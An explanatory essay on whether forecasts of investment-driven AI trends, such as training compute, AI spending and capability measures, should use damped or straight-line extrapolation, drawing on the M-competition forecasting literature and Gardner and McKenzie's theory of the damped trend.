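# Damped or straight-line forecasts for AI trends driven by investment

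## What a damped trend is, and which AI trends are in question

A damped trend forecast continues the recent trend in a series but shrinks it by a fixed proportion each period, so the predicted path eventually levels off. A straight-line forecast continues the latest estimated trend unchanged. Statisticians have compared the two for decades, most publicly in the M-competitions, where forecasting methods predict the withheld final stretch of thousands of mostly business and economic series. Damped forecasts have usually had smaller errors.

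People who forecast artificial intelligence tend to extend recent trends in a straight line. *AI in 2030*, a report that the research institute Epoch AI wrote on commission from Google DeepMind, starts by assuming that recent growth will continue "unless there is some obvious reason to prevent this". If the competition result carries over to AI, forecasts made this way are too high. For a quantity that has been growing fivefold a year, the forecast could be too high by a factor of eight or forty after five years, depending on how strong the damping is. But companies deliberately sustain AI trends by spending more every year, so the sales and production figures of ordinary business may be a poor guide to them.

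### Level, trend and the damping factor

*Exponential smoothing* (Gardner, 2005) traces the usual straight-line method to Charles Holt, who developed it in the 1950s. Holt's method keeps two running estimates. The level is the current value of the series with the noise averaged out, and the trend is how much the level has lately been changing per period. After each observation, the new level is a weighted average of the observation and the value the method had predicted for it. The new trend is a weighted average of the latest change in the level and the old trend. To forecast h periods ahead, the method adds h times the trend to the level. With a level of 100 and a trend of 10, it forecasts 110, 120, 130 and so on indefinitely.

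In 1985 Everette Gardner and Eddie McKenzie put a damping factor, φ (phi), into the method. It is the share of the trend that survives from one period to the next. The forecast, as Gardner and McKenzie (2009), in *Why the damped trend works*, write it, becomes:

forecast for h periods ahead = level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × trend

With φ = 0.8, the series that stood at 100 is forecast to rise by 8, then 6.4, then 5.12. The formula reduces to Holt's when φ = 1, because the bracket then equals h. With φ = 0, the trend drops out and the forecast stays constant at the level.

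For any φ between 0 and 1, the bracket is a geometric series with sum φ(1 − φ^h)/(1 − φ), which approaches φ/(1 − φ) as h grows. At φ = 0.8 the limit is 4, so the forecast never adds more than four periods of growth at today's pace, and the example series levels off just below 140. The limit is nine periods at φ = 0.9, 19 at 0.95, and 49 at 0.98. Small differences in φ can therefore produce very different long-range forecasts.

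Forecasters rarely pick φ by hand. Software tries values of φ together with the two smoothing weights and keeps the combination that would have given the smallest squared errors on past data. Gardner and McKenzie interpret the fitted φ as a measure of how persistent the trends in a series are.

### What damping does to exponential growth

Holt's trend is an amount added each period, whereas most AI series multiply. The usual remedy is a log scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples: the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year makes a straight line on such a scale, and the slope of the line is the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. One can take logs, apply the damped formula, and convert the answer back. If G is the latest growth factor per period, the result is:

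forecast for h periods ahead = level × G^(φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

Damping now applies to the exponent, so the first period's growth factor is G^φ, the next is that factor raised to the power φ, and each later one is closer to 1. Under a damped log trend, then, the percentage growth rate fades toward zero and the quantity approaches a ceiling. Taylor's *Exponential smoothing with a damped multiplicative trend* (2003) reaches the same form of forecast without taking logs. His method estimates the growth rate by smoothing the ratios of successive levels, then multiplies the level by that rate, damping it further each period.

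Suppose a quantity of compute is 1 today and has been growing 5x a year. The straight-line forecast multiplies it by 5 every year. The damped forecast with φ = 0.8 multiplies it by 3.6 in the first year, then by 2.8, 2.3, 1.9 and 1.7 in the following years.

| Years ahead | Straight line (φ = 1) | φ = 0.9 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 25 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 125 | 51 | 23 |
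| 5 | 3,125 | 377 | 76 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 12,500 | 313 |
| Ceiling | none | 1.95 million | 625 |

The choice makes little difference for a year or so, but at five years the straight-line forecast is about eight times the milder damped forecast and 41 times the harsher one. Gardner points out that damped forecasts of this kind can curve upward in the near term, though they must eventually flatten. At φ = 0.9, the illustrative series adds more units in its fifth year than in its first four combined.

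Two technicalities can change these numbers a good deal. φ belongs to a length of period, and a value from monthly data means something else on yearly data. A φ of 0.8 per month allows four further *months* of growth, which for the same 5x-a-year series puts the ceiling at 1.7 times today's value. And some versions of the method leave the first step undamped. Gardner, who saw no statistical reason for that choice, describes one by Hyndman and colleagues in which the bracket begins with 1. With φ = 0.8 the five-year multiple is then 224 rather than 76. (When software fits φ afresh for each version, the gap may shrink.)

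Damping is also different from shrinking the slope, which means forecasting a lower but constant growth rate. Replacing 5x a year with a steady 3x gives 243 after five years, between the two damped forecasts in the table. After ten years it gives about 59,000, far above both, and the forecast has no ceiling.

### Training compute and spending

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train an AI model. *AI in 2030* estimates that it has grown 4–5x a year since 2010 and projects that the largest models will take about 10^29 FLOP by 2030. An earlier Epoch AI study of the obstacles to scaling put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It also compared growth of 4x a year with the fastest years of mobile phone adoption (2x a year in the 1980s) and solar installation (1.5x a year in the 2000s).

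The newest figures are for hardware, which has grown more slowly than training runs. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3x a year. The computing power used for training can grow faster than the chip supply for a time because a single frontier run (one for a leading-edge model) uses only a small share of installed capacity, which *AI in 2030* estimates at about 2.5%.

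Spending is the second series. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. This spending covers serving customers as well as training. The cost of training a single frontier model has risen more slowly, by about 2.5x a year according to *AI in 2030*. The cloud companies that build many of the data centres start from a much higher base. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) has their capital expenditure on course for $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027.

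An identity ties the two series together:

training compute = spending on hardware × price-performance × length of the training run

Spending here means the dollar value of the chip cluster used for training. Price-performance is the computing power, in operations per second, that each dollar buys. Multiplying these two terms by the length of the run gives training compute, the total number of operations. (Strictly, the product includes a fourth term, the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieves.) The terms' growth factors therefore multiply too, and on a log scale their slopes add up to the slope of training compute.

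Epoch AI has estimated a version of this sum for leading models since 2018. The number of chips per run grew 1.69x a year, the speed of each chip 1.41x, and the length of runs 1.53x. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed is equivalent to multiplying spending by price-performance, because the price of a chip cancels out. The three medians multiply to 3.6x a year, while a direct fit to training compute gives 4.2x. Epoch AI attributes the difference to gaps in the data, because the combined growth is 4.3x for models with all three figures on record. The fourth term adds little, perhaps 1.1x a year, based on data from 22 models.

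The terms need not slow down together. Epoch AI judges training runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomic, partly because hardware and algorithms improve during a run, so a developer who starts later can do better. On trend, frontier runs would reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. They may have stopped lengthening already, since *AI in 2030* cites reports of frontier runs settling at around two months. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts growth since 2020 at 4.8x a year for frontier compute and 1.4x a year for run length. If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute would grow about 3.4x a year. Growth would drop once and then hold, which is a case of shrinking the slope. For compute growth to fade toward zero, as a damped trend assumes, spending and price-performance would have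 to stop growing as well.

### Two measures of capability

Compute and money are inputs. To measure results, forecasters rely heavily on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured as the time a skilled human would need. The tasks come mostly from software engineering and research. In its January 2026 revision, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729.

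METR's time horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024, or roughly 3.6x, 7x and 17x a year. A forecaster therefore has to choose which trend to damp, and that choice can matter more than φ. Damping the 17x trend at φ = 0.8 still gives first-year growth of nearly 10x, well above the 7x from the undamped 2023 trend. The measurements are also sparse for the longest tasks, which matter most for forecasting. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take a human eight hours or more and had estimated the rest, and the newest models already succeeded at most of the suite.

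The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines scores from a wider range of benchmarks (standard sets of problems) into one number per model. Only differences between scores are meaningful. According to Globaia, which publishes a chart of the index, the scale is arbitrary and is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 166, in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. The rate for models without that ability was 6 points a year.

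The time horizon's path looks straight only on a log scale, so Epoch AI takes its logarithm. The ECI rises by points, so the original damped formula applies to it directly. Five more years at 14 points a year would add 70 points. With damping at φ = 0.8, they would add 38, and the ceiling would lie 56 points above today's best score. It is hard to choose between those forecasts from the data, because the current trend line is based on only 13 record-setting models, too few to estimate φ with any confidence.

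### Why investment might matter

An ordinary firm's sales depend on the choices of many customers and competitors, while training compute depends more directly on how much a handful of developers decide to buy. They make these decisions early. *AI in 2030* describes spending plans that already cover the next generation of clusters, out to 2028. Success may also fund further growth. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, describe a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue buys compute, and compute makes better AI. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August.

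Dependence on investment could equally make a trend fragile. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that recent growth rates in compute require exponentially increasing capital, and that the largest developers are planning projects that cost far more than their profits could cover. *AI in 2030* names investment as the largest uncertainty in its projection. You and Bye leave open whether revenue growth will fall from 3x a year to 2x, then to 50%, and then to the 20–30% of today's mature technology giants, or whether each new level of capability will bring a new wave of adoption and sustain growth.

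## What the forecasting competitions found, and on which series

*The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reported the first of the M-competitions. It used 1,001 series, of which 181 were yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly. Forecasts ran up to six years ahead for the yearly series, eight quarters for the quarterly series and 18 months for the monthly series.

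### Damping in the first competition

The damped trend came too late to be included in the competition. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested it on the same 1,001 series under the same rules, alongside Holt's method, which uses a straight-line trend. They measured each error as a percentage of the actual value.

| Steps ahead | Holt, mean error (%) | Damped, mean error (%) | Holt, median error (%) | Damped, median error (%) |
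|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 19.7 | 17.9 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| 12 | 19.9 | 16.7 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| 18 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 13.0 | 11.9 |
| All horizons | 18.1 | 16.2 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

Damping lowered the mean error by about 10% overall, and by more at long horizons. It lowered the median error, the error on a typical series, by only about 5%, and hardly changed it up to six steps ahead. This suggests that damping helped mainly by preventing some very large misses. The error measure also favours low forecasts, because a forecast of a positive quantity can be too low by at most 100% of the actual value but too high by any amount. A method that lowers the forecasts for rising series therefore avoids the worst scores. All the figures beyond eight steps come from monthly series.

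AI forecasts usually look years ahead, so the yearly series are the most relevant. Gardner and McKenzie broke down the errors by type of data for a sample of 111 series, only 20 of them yearly. Most of the 20 had a strong trend. The fitting procedure set the damping factor φ below 1 for only about a fifth of them, and the damped method was about as accurate as Holt's. Trends were far more erratic in the quarterly and monthly series. The procedure damped the trend in more than 70% of these, and the damped method was more accurate than Holt's.

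Damping every series regardless of its trend made forecasts less accurate for some of them. FORSYS, a proprietary system that many European companies used, did this, and damped more heavily where the data were noisier. In the first competition it generally had the best median error but a poor mean, because it made a few extremely large errors. Gardner and McKenzie observed that its long-range forecasts ran well below the data when a series had a strong trend.

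Part of the poor record of Holt's method came from its starting values rather than from the lack of damping. The competition's version of the method had a mean error of 22.9%. Gardner and McKenzie reduced this to 18.1% by choosing better starting values for the level and the trend, and then to 16.2% by adding damping. The starting values therefore accounted for just over 70% of the total improvement.

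Later studies mostly agree that damping helps. *Golden rule of forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015) found that it reduced error by 12% on average across eight papers and improved accuracy in all but one. An earlier review by Armstrong found a gain of about 4.6%. The eight papers are not fully independent, since at least three used data from the first competition. Armstrong and colleagues recommend damping for variable or unstable series but exempt Moore's law, the doubling of computer performance roughly every two years, because they expect its causes to persist.

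### Theta and half the slope

*The M3-Competition* (Makridakis and Hibon, 2000) reported the third competition, which had 3,003 series and the same horizons for yearly, quarterly and monthly data. M3 used a different error measure, the symmetric percentage error, which divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual value. The damped trend had a mean error of 13.6%. Theta, a new method from Assimakopoulos and Nikolopoulos, did better, with mean errors of 13.0% over all series and 17.0% on the yearly ones.

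The inventors' description of Theta is complicated, but Hyndman and Billah showed in 2003 that a much simpler method produces the same forecasts:

forecast for h periods ahead = level + h × (slope ÷ 2)

The Theta method takes its level from simple exponential smoothing, a running average that gives recent observations more weight. Its slope is half that of a straight line fitted to the whole series and stays constant over the forecast, whereas the slope of a damped trend fades to zero.

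For the earlier example of a series that stands at 100 and has been rising by 10 a year, Theta adds 5 every year indefinitely. After six years, Theta's forecast is 130, almost the same as the 129.5 from the damped trend with φ = 0.8. After 20 years, Theta's forecast is 200 and the damped trend's is 139.5. Yearly forecasts in the competitions stopped at six years, so the results offer little evidence on whether growth eventually stops or continues at a lower rate. For a forecast of AI compute in 2040, that question would matter more than the small difference in accuracy between the two methods.

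### How often fitted models damped the trend

Theta halves every slope, while the damped trend lets the data determine φ. In *Why the damped trend works*, Gardner and McKenzie fitted the damped method to all the M3 series and recorded the values that minimised past errors. The fit produced some form of damping in 84% of the series when they estimated the starting level and trend from the first five observations, and in 70% when they used all the observations. Almost all the remaining series kept a full, undamped trend. Adding up the undamped cases in their tables gives these shares:

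| Type of series | Undamped, starting values from first five observations (%) | Undamped, starting values from all observations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 29.0 | 42.8 |
| Quarterly | 20.1 | 33.5 |
| Monthly | 5.2 | 21.3 |
| All M3 series | 15.0 | 29.7 |

Yearly trends persisted more often than monthly ones, but the fit still damped more than half of the yearly series. These counts don't measure how strong the damping was. A φ of 0.99 counts as damped, even though it takes about 69 periods to halve the trend. The procedure also capped φ at 1, so it put series with accelerating growth in the undamped group.

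For almost a quarter of the M3 series, the best fit was an initial trend that shrank steadily from the first observation onward. Growth in those series had been slowing long before the forecast date, but growth in training compute has shown no such slowdown.

Other work on yearly data suggests that knowing what drives a series can help. Collopy and Armstrong built a system of 99 rules that weighted several extrapolations according to features of each series, including experts' judgments of the forces acting on it. Armstrong and colleagues report that, on yearly series from the first competition, its median error was 18% lower at one year ahead and 42% lower at six than that of the next most accurate method, an equal-weights average of forecasts. But the rules may not account for all of this improvement. In *Rule-Based Forecasting vs. Damped-Trend Exponential Smoothing*, Gardner obtained comparable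 accuracy from a plain damped trend by fitting it to minimise absolute errors rather than squared ones, which gives outliers less influence.

### Series with steady trends

The best-known evidence against damping comes from data on telephone circuits. *Generalising about univariate forecasting methods* (Fildes, Hibon and colleagues, 1998) tested whether the first competition's conclusions held for more uniform data. It used 261 monthly series from a single US state, each counting the circuits of one type in service in one locality. About two thirds of the series declined steadily. Over horizons of one to 18 months, Holt's method had a mean error of 8.05% and the damped trend 9.72%. Robust trend did best, with 6.19%. It extends a straight line from the last observation, and the line's slope is the median of the past monthly changes, with some adjustments, so a few unusual months hardly affect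 it.

Holt's method beat the damped trend, a result so unexpected that Armstrong called for a replication. Gardner and Diaz-Saiz (2008) attempted one in *Exponential smoothing in the telecommunications data*. They first searched more thoroughly for the best parameters, then trimmed early data from series whose trend had reversed, and then minimised absolute rather than squared errors. They also added Theta and simple smoothing with drift, which extends a fixed slope with no damping.

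| Method | Mean error published in 1998 (%) | Better parameter search (%) | Trimmed data as well (%) | Absolute errors as well (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holt | 8.05 | 8.10 | 7.92 | 7.37 |
| Damped trend | 9.72 | 7.82 | 7.24 | 6.84 |
| Theta | not tested | 8.47 | 7.60 | 7.57 |
| Simple smoothing with drift | not tested | 7.37 | 7.10 | 6.23 |

The better parameter search alone put the damped trend ahead of Holt's method, and the other two changes widened its lead. The trimming, which Gardner and Diaz-Saiz call ad hoc, is the most debatable of the three. About a quarter of the series rose before they began to fall, and Gardner and Diaz-Saiz dropped the rising part, partly because they knew from the industry that circuit numbers should decline. They also could not reproduce some of the published results for Holt's method.

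The damped trend was still not the best method. Simple smoothing with drift had a lower error at every stage, and its final error of 6.23% was practically the same as robust trend's. Both methods extend the full slope. Theta, which uses half of it, came last in the final comparison. Gardner and Diaz-Saiz suggest that most of the trends were so consistent that the initial slope estimate needed no revision. This may also explain why damping improved on Holt's method, which keeps revising the slope as new data arrive. Noise can then tilt the forecast, and damping limits the resulting error. A slope based on the whole history is less affected by noise and may need no damping if the trend is steady.

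The series in the first competition, however, did not typically have steady trends. Robust trend had been ideal for a different population of series, but when Fildes and colleagues ran it on these 1,001, it did worse than both the damped trend and simple smoothing with no trend.

Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, took the 998 monthly M3 series with at least 126 observations and found a statistically significant trend in 894. They divided each method's average error over the next 18 months by that of a no-change forecast, which repeats the last value after adjusting for the season. On the trending series, the damped trend scored 0.95, an average error 5% lower than that of no change. ARIMA, a family of models that predict a series from its own past values and errors, scored 0.99, and Holt's method scored 1.19.

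The figure for Holt's method probably exaggerates how much extending a trend in full hurts accuracy. Fildes and Petropoulos appear to have run the method without seasonal adjustment, and without it even the no-change forecast scored 1.13. Holt-Winters, which adds seasonality to Holt's method, is a fairer comparison and scored 1.08. So even where the past trend was statistically significant, extending it in full did worse than assuming no trend. A trend can be statistically significant and still be unstable. However, Fildes and Petropoulos note that Theta, which uses a constant slope, performed well on the same series in a companion study. They accept conservative forecasting as advice for the average situation but object to applying it automatically.

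### M4 and growth in percentages

*The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) compared 61 methods on 100,000 series. Its benchmark, Comb, was the plain average of three forecasts: simple smoothing with no trend, Holt's method with a full trend, and the damped trend. Averaging them has much the same effect as halving the slope, as the Theta method does. If all three start from the same level and slope and the damping factor φ is 0.8, Comb adds 2.98 years of growth at that slope over six years, compared with 3 for Theta and 2.95 for the damped trend alone.

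Makridakis and Petropoulos (2020) reported in *The M4 competition* that sixteen methods had lower errors than Comb. The winning method, by Slawek Smyl of Uber, improved on Comb by 9.4%. It combined exponential smoothing with a neural network that learned from all the series together. In *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) ran Smyl's program on 10,000 artificial series designed to resemble the yearly M4 data. Its mean error was 13.1% when it learned from all the series together, but 17.8%, no better than a no-change forecast, when it ran on each series separately. Most of its advantage appears to have come from learning how series of that kind usually behave. A forecaster of AI compute has no similar collection of series to learn from.

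The standard methods in M4 fitted their trends in raw units, and Gardner and McKenzie's damped trend is additive too. For slow growth, using raw units or a log scale makes little difference. A quantity growing 3% a year rises by 18% in six years if its yearly increase stays constant, and by 19% if its percentage growth does. The difference is much larger for a quantity growing 5x a year. If it rose from 0.2 to 1 last year, adding the same 0.8 each year brings it to 5 after five years, while a straight line on a log scale brings it to 3,125. The straight-line forecasts that did badly in the competitions therefore assumed much slower growth than the straight-line forecasts people make for AI, which are usually straight on a log scale.

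Castle and colleagues found that taking logs lowered Theta's error on the yearly M3 data from 16.7% to 16.0%. Such small differences are fragile, since dropping the final observation of each series changed which log-based version of Theta came first. They also ran a test on the yearly M4 data available to competitors, holding back the last six years. Ordinary Theta, in raw units, had an error 12% below that of the no-change forecast. A simplified version that mostly worked in logs and halved the average growth rate was 25% below, and two other methods that reduce growth rates were 24% and 27% below. These results support shrinking growth rates as well as raw increases. However, the comparison did not include a log trend at its full slope, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the shrinking.

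Exponential growth was common in the M4 data, but it was slow. The artificial series that Castle and colleagues used give an idea of the rates. Their typical growth rate is 3% a year, with a standard deviation of three percentage points across series, and large shocks hit about one year in a hundred. Only about 2% of such series have an underlying growth rate above 9% a year, whereas training compute has been growing by 300–400% a year. The real M4 data contain some breaks too extreme for the simulation to reproduce, so a few of the real series may have grown much faster for a time.

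Castle and colleagues also varied the growth rate in their simulation. They compared the halved log trend with Cardt, which averages that trend with the two other growth-reducing methods and then refines the result. With typical growth of 1% a year, the two were nearly tied. At 5% a year, the halved log trend had an error of 16.6% and Cardt 14.7%. The gap also widened when they reduced the noise around the trend. Halving the slope regardless of the data thus seems to add more error when growth is fast or steady. In a version where growth accelerated slightly, the errors were 28.0% for the halved log trend, 44.3% for ordinary Theta and 20.8% for Cardt. Such acceleration did not fit the yearly M4 data, but METR's time horizon has doubled faster since 2024 than over its full record.

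### How representative the series are

The organisers of the first competition chose series by quota to cover a wide range, and they state that the sample was not random. The sample had 302 series from individual firms, 236 from industries, 319 on national economies and 144 on population. M4 had six categories: demographic, finance, industry, macroeconomic, microeconomic and other. Yearly, quarterly and monthly series made up 95% of its data. Each yearly series had at least 13 observations, which is more than several AI trends have.

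Forecasters at Google, writing in *The M4 Forecasting Competition* (2019), praised the competition but noted some differences between it and forecasting in practice. Like Fildes and colleagues with the telephone data, they questioned how far the results apply to everyday business forecasting. The results apply even less directly to AI compute, which is a single series with extreme growth, and forecasters know a good deal about its causes. M4 competitors had no such knowledge because, as Castle and colleagues point out, the organisers had removed the names and dates from the series. Nobody could check whether a trend came from a passing fashion or from factories already under construction.

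## The case for damping as a hedge against a break

The competitions found that damping usually helps but did not establish why. One explanation could apply to AI even if AI trends don't resemble business data. Fast growth has to end eventually, but forecasters can rarely predict when the break will come. They can still allow for it by treating each coming year as one in which growth might stop. Averaging over the possible dates gives a forecast that bends gradually, even though in each possible future growth continues at full speed until it stops.

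### A trend that may end in any year

Gardner and McKenzie first damped the trend because straight lines tended to overshoot. McKenzie and Gardner (2010) later gave the method a theoretical basis in *Damped trend exponential smoothing*. They start from R. G. Brown's idea that a series consists of segments. The trend is roughly constant within a segment but can change, sometimes abruptly, from one segment to the next.

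Their random-coefficient model includes a random variable A, which equals 1 with probability φ and 0 with probability 1 − φ in each period:

new trend = A × old trend + shock

If A is 1, the old trend continues, slightly altered by the shock, and if A is 0, a new, unrelated trend replaces it. The shock averages zero and A averages φ, so the expected trend is φ times today's after one period, φ² times after two, and so on. Adding these expected trends to the level gives the damped forecast. McKenzie and Gardner show that this forecast has the smallest expected squared error for a series of this kind.

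In this model, φ is the probability that the trend survives another period, so the trend lasts φ/(1 − φ) more periods on average, or nine at φ = 0.9 and one at φ = 0.5. A damped forecast has a ceiling because it never adds more growth than the trend is expected to produce before it ends.

McKenzie and Gardner used to regard a damped trend as a good approximation to a straight one at short range, and a better choice at long range because straight lines eventually fail. The theory led them to see the breaking trend as the more realistic description and the straight line as its short-range approximation. At φ = 0.9, today's trend has a 90% chance of lasting one year and a 35% chance of lasting ten.

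In *Why the damped trend works*, Gardner and McKenzie describe a simpler case, in which the trend drops to zero at a random date. If the trend is on a log scale, the quantity grows 5x a year until the break and then stays flat. It grows in the third year only if the trend has survived three times, which has probability 0.9³, or 0.73. The third year therefore adds 0.73 of a full year's growth to the expected log level. The expected total over five years is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 + 0.59, or 3.69 years of growth, and 5 to the power 3.69 is 377. The damped forecast gives the same result, as it does for any φ and any horizon.

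### Three forecasts from the same odds

Five years ahead, this example has six possible outcomes:

| Years of growth before the break | Probability (%) | Multiple of today's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 5 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 25 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 125 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 625 |
| 5 (no break yet) | 59.0 | 3,125 |

A single forecast has to summarise these outcomes, and the best summary depends on the loss function, which sets the penalty for each error.

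| Forecast | After 5 years | After 10 years | Expected loss it minimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3,125 | 15,625 | Absolute error, in FLOP or in logs |
| Mean | about 1,900 | 3.5 million | Squared error in FLOP |
| Mean log, converted back (the damped trend) | 377 | 12,500 | Squared error in logs |

The median after five years is the straight-line forecast, because growth is more likely than not to last that long. The median minimises absolute error because it balances the chances of being too high and too low as evenly as the possible outcomes allow. The mean minimises squared error, which penalises large misses heavily. If error is measured in FLOP, the largest misses come from forecasting too little when growth continues, and the 3,125x outcome alone accounts for 97% of the mean.

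On a log scale, a forecast ten times too high counts the same as one ten times too low. An early break then matters much more, and the best forecast falls to 377x. When the outcome is uncertain, converting an average of logs back to ordinary units always gives a figure below the mean. Castle and colleagues convert their log forecasts back this way, without correcting toward the mean.

Damping is therefore the right hedge for someone who measures errors as ratios and especially wants to avoid large ones. That may suit a forecaster of AI capability, if capability depends on the logarithm of compute. Someone estimating the expected number of chips or electricity demand needs the mean. On these odds, the straight-line figure is the most likely outcome for any horizon up to 21 years.

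The mean also has a different shape from the damped trend. After the first year it grows by almost exactly 4.5x a year (0.9 times 5) and has no ceiling, so a forecaster who wants the mean should shrink the slope a little and keep it constant. The median follows the straight line for six years and then stays at 15,625, because the trend has less than an even chance of lasting seven years. The damped forecast overtakes the median in year eleven. By the standard of absolute error, it is therefore too low at five years and too high at twenty.

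The competitions' percentage errors lead to stranger forecasts. Under the first competition's measure, which favours low forecasts, the best five-year forecast in this example is no growth, because a forecast of 3,125x would be wrong by more than 300,000% if growth stopped at once. Under M3's symmetric percentage error, the best forecast is 3,125x. For growth this fast, a method's rank could depend more on the error measure than on how well the method described the series.

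The differences are smaller for the Epoch Capabilities Index. It is forecast without taking logs, so the damped forecast is also the mean. With a trend of 14 points a year and φ = 0.9, the mean gain over five years is 52 points and the median is 70.

Gardner first used damping in inventory control for the Navy, where it had a clear purpose because forecasting too much demand for spare parts left excess stock (Gardner, 2015, *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*). The damped trend cut the money tied up in inventory by 7%, or $30 million, compared with simple smoothing, while a straight-line trend consistently overestimated demand. An inventory system makes thousands of forecasts, so misses on parts whose trends continued can offset misses on parts whose trends broke. Training compute will have only one outcome, so its miss can't be offset in this way. In the example, it has an 86%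 chance of ending either at 25x or less or at 3,125x, far from the forecast of 377x.

### Breaks that distort the estimated slope

Castle and colleagues also connect damping with breaks. They argue that small shocks hit economic series regularly, and that financial crises, trade wars, conflicts and policy changes can cause large ones. Their first forecasting principle is to damp trends and growth rates. They also recommend averaging in robust forecasts, which adapt quickly after a break.

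A robust forecast adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. Suppose a model with a fixed growth rate predicted that compute would grow 5x in a year and it grew 2x. The model's ordinary forecast for the following year is still 5x, while the robust forecast is 2x. The correction removes the error at once if growth really has slowed, but repeats it if the bad year was a fluke. It also roughly doubles the variance of the one-year forecast error, and the variance grows quickly when the correction is applied over several steps. Castle and colleagues limit the correction to two standard deviations of past errors and apply half of it, which in this example would give about 3.2x. This smaller correction improved one-year-ahead forecasts slightly but consistently on the yearly M4 series and made little difference on the monthly ones.

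Such corrections make damping less necessary for a forecaster who can revise every year, because a missed break then leads to only about a year's error. They offer less protection to someone who has to commit to a five-year plan.

In Castle and colleagues' simulated yearly data, unlike in the random-coefficient model, each break moves the level once, up or down, by at least five times the usual yearly noise and leaves the underlying growth rate unchanged. Damping can still help, because the jump distorts the estimated slope. In a typical simulated series, the smallest upward jump raises the level by about 36%. Over 28 yearly observations, that adds 1.1 percentage points to an estimated growth rate that should be about 3%, and halving the slope also halves this error.

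Such a jump would have little effect on the growth rate estimated from the full record of training compute, because compute grows so fast. Even a one-off tripling, spread over fifteen years, would raise the estimate only from 5x to 5.4x a year. A jump can distort the estimate from a short record much more. In the two years of METR's recent trend, a one-off doubling could make underlying growth of 12x a year look like the measured 17x.

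Damping can also help if growth continues, because a slope estimated from too little data can be too steep. In 2018 Amodei and Hernandez estimated that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. With about ten times as much data, Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* put the doubling time closer to six months. Over five years, the earlier estimate implies growth of about 205,000x and the later one about 1,000x. Damping the earlier estimate at φ = 0.9 would have given 8,200x, which is still too high but much closer to the later estimate.

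### Breaks that raise growth

Training compute has already had one large upward break. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind Epoch AI's estimate, found that compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months once deep learning took hold in the early 2010s. Annual growth rose from about 1.5x to 4x. A forecaster who extended the old trend for ten years from the break would have predicted a 64-fold increase. Damping the trend at φ = 0.9 would have reduced that to 11-fold. Ten years at the new rate gives about a million-fold increase, so damping would have lowered a forecast that was already far too low.

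In an alternative version of Gardner and McKenzie's model, the trend after a break takes a new non-zero value, drawn at random from a distribution with a mean of zero. Upward and downward trends cancel on average, so the expected log level still follows the damped trend.

This argument for damping depends mostly on the assumption of a zero mean, which is hard to defend for training compute. Under that assumption, a new trend is as likely to fall as to rise. Sales of a product may well behave that way, but the size of the largest training run to date can never fall. If new growth rates are instead centred on the current one, so that a break is as likely to double the slope as to eliminate it, the expected log level follows the straight line and damping has no justification. Holt's method rests on a similar assumption, since the trend in its underlying model drifts up or down with no tendency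 to return to zero. The possibility of a break therefore doesn't justify damping unless there is also a reason to think that breaks will mostly lower growth.

If breaks can raise growth as well as lower it, the mean forecast in FLOP may even lie above the straight line. Suppose growth of 5x a year has a 10% chance of breaking next year, and a break is equally likely to change it to 25x or to 1x. Averaging the logs still gives 5x for that year, but averaging the growth factors themselves gives 5.8x.

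Growth could also fall back to a lower positive rate. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* assumes this in a simulation that starts from 2022. In each of its 10,000 paths, growth slows around a randomly drawn date, from a six-month doubling time toward the older rate associated with Moore's law. Epoch AI gave 75% weight to the fast trend lasting about eight more years, 20% to about twelve and 5% to about eighteen.

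In the 5x example with φ = 0.9, suppose that a break lowers growth to 1.5x a year instead of stopping it. The damped forecast is then about 650x after five years instead of 377x, and about 70,000x after ten years instead of 12,500x. It also no longer has a ceiling. Damping toward the older rate is debatable. Gardner knows of no evidence for damping a short-term trend toward a long-term one, and he points out that a lasting change in the long-term trend will at first look like a short-term departure from it.

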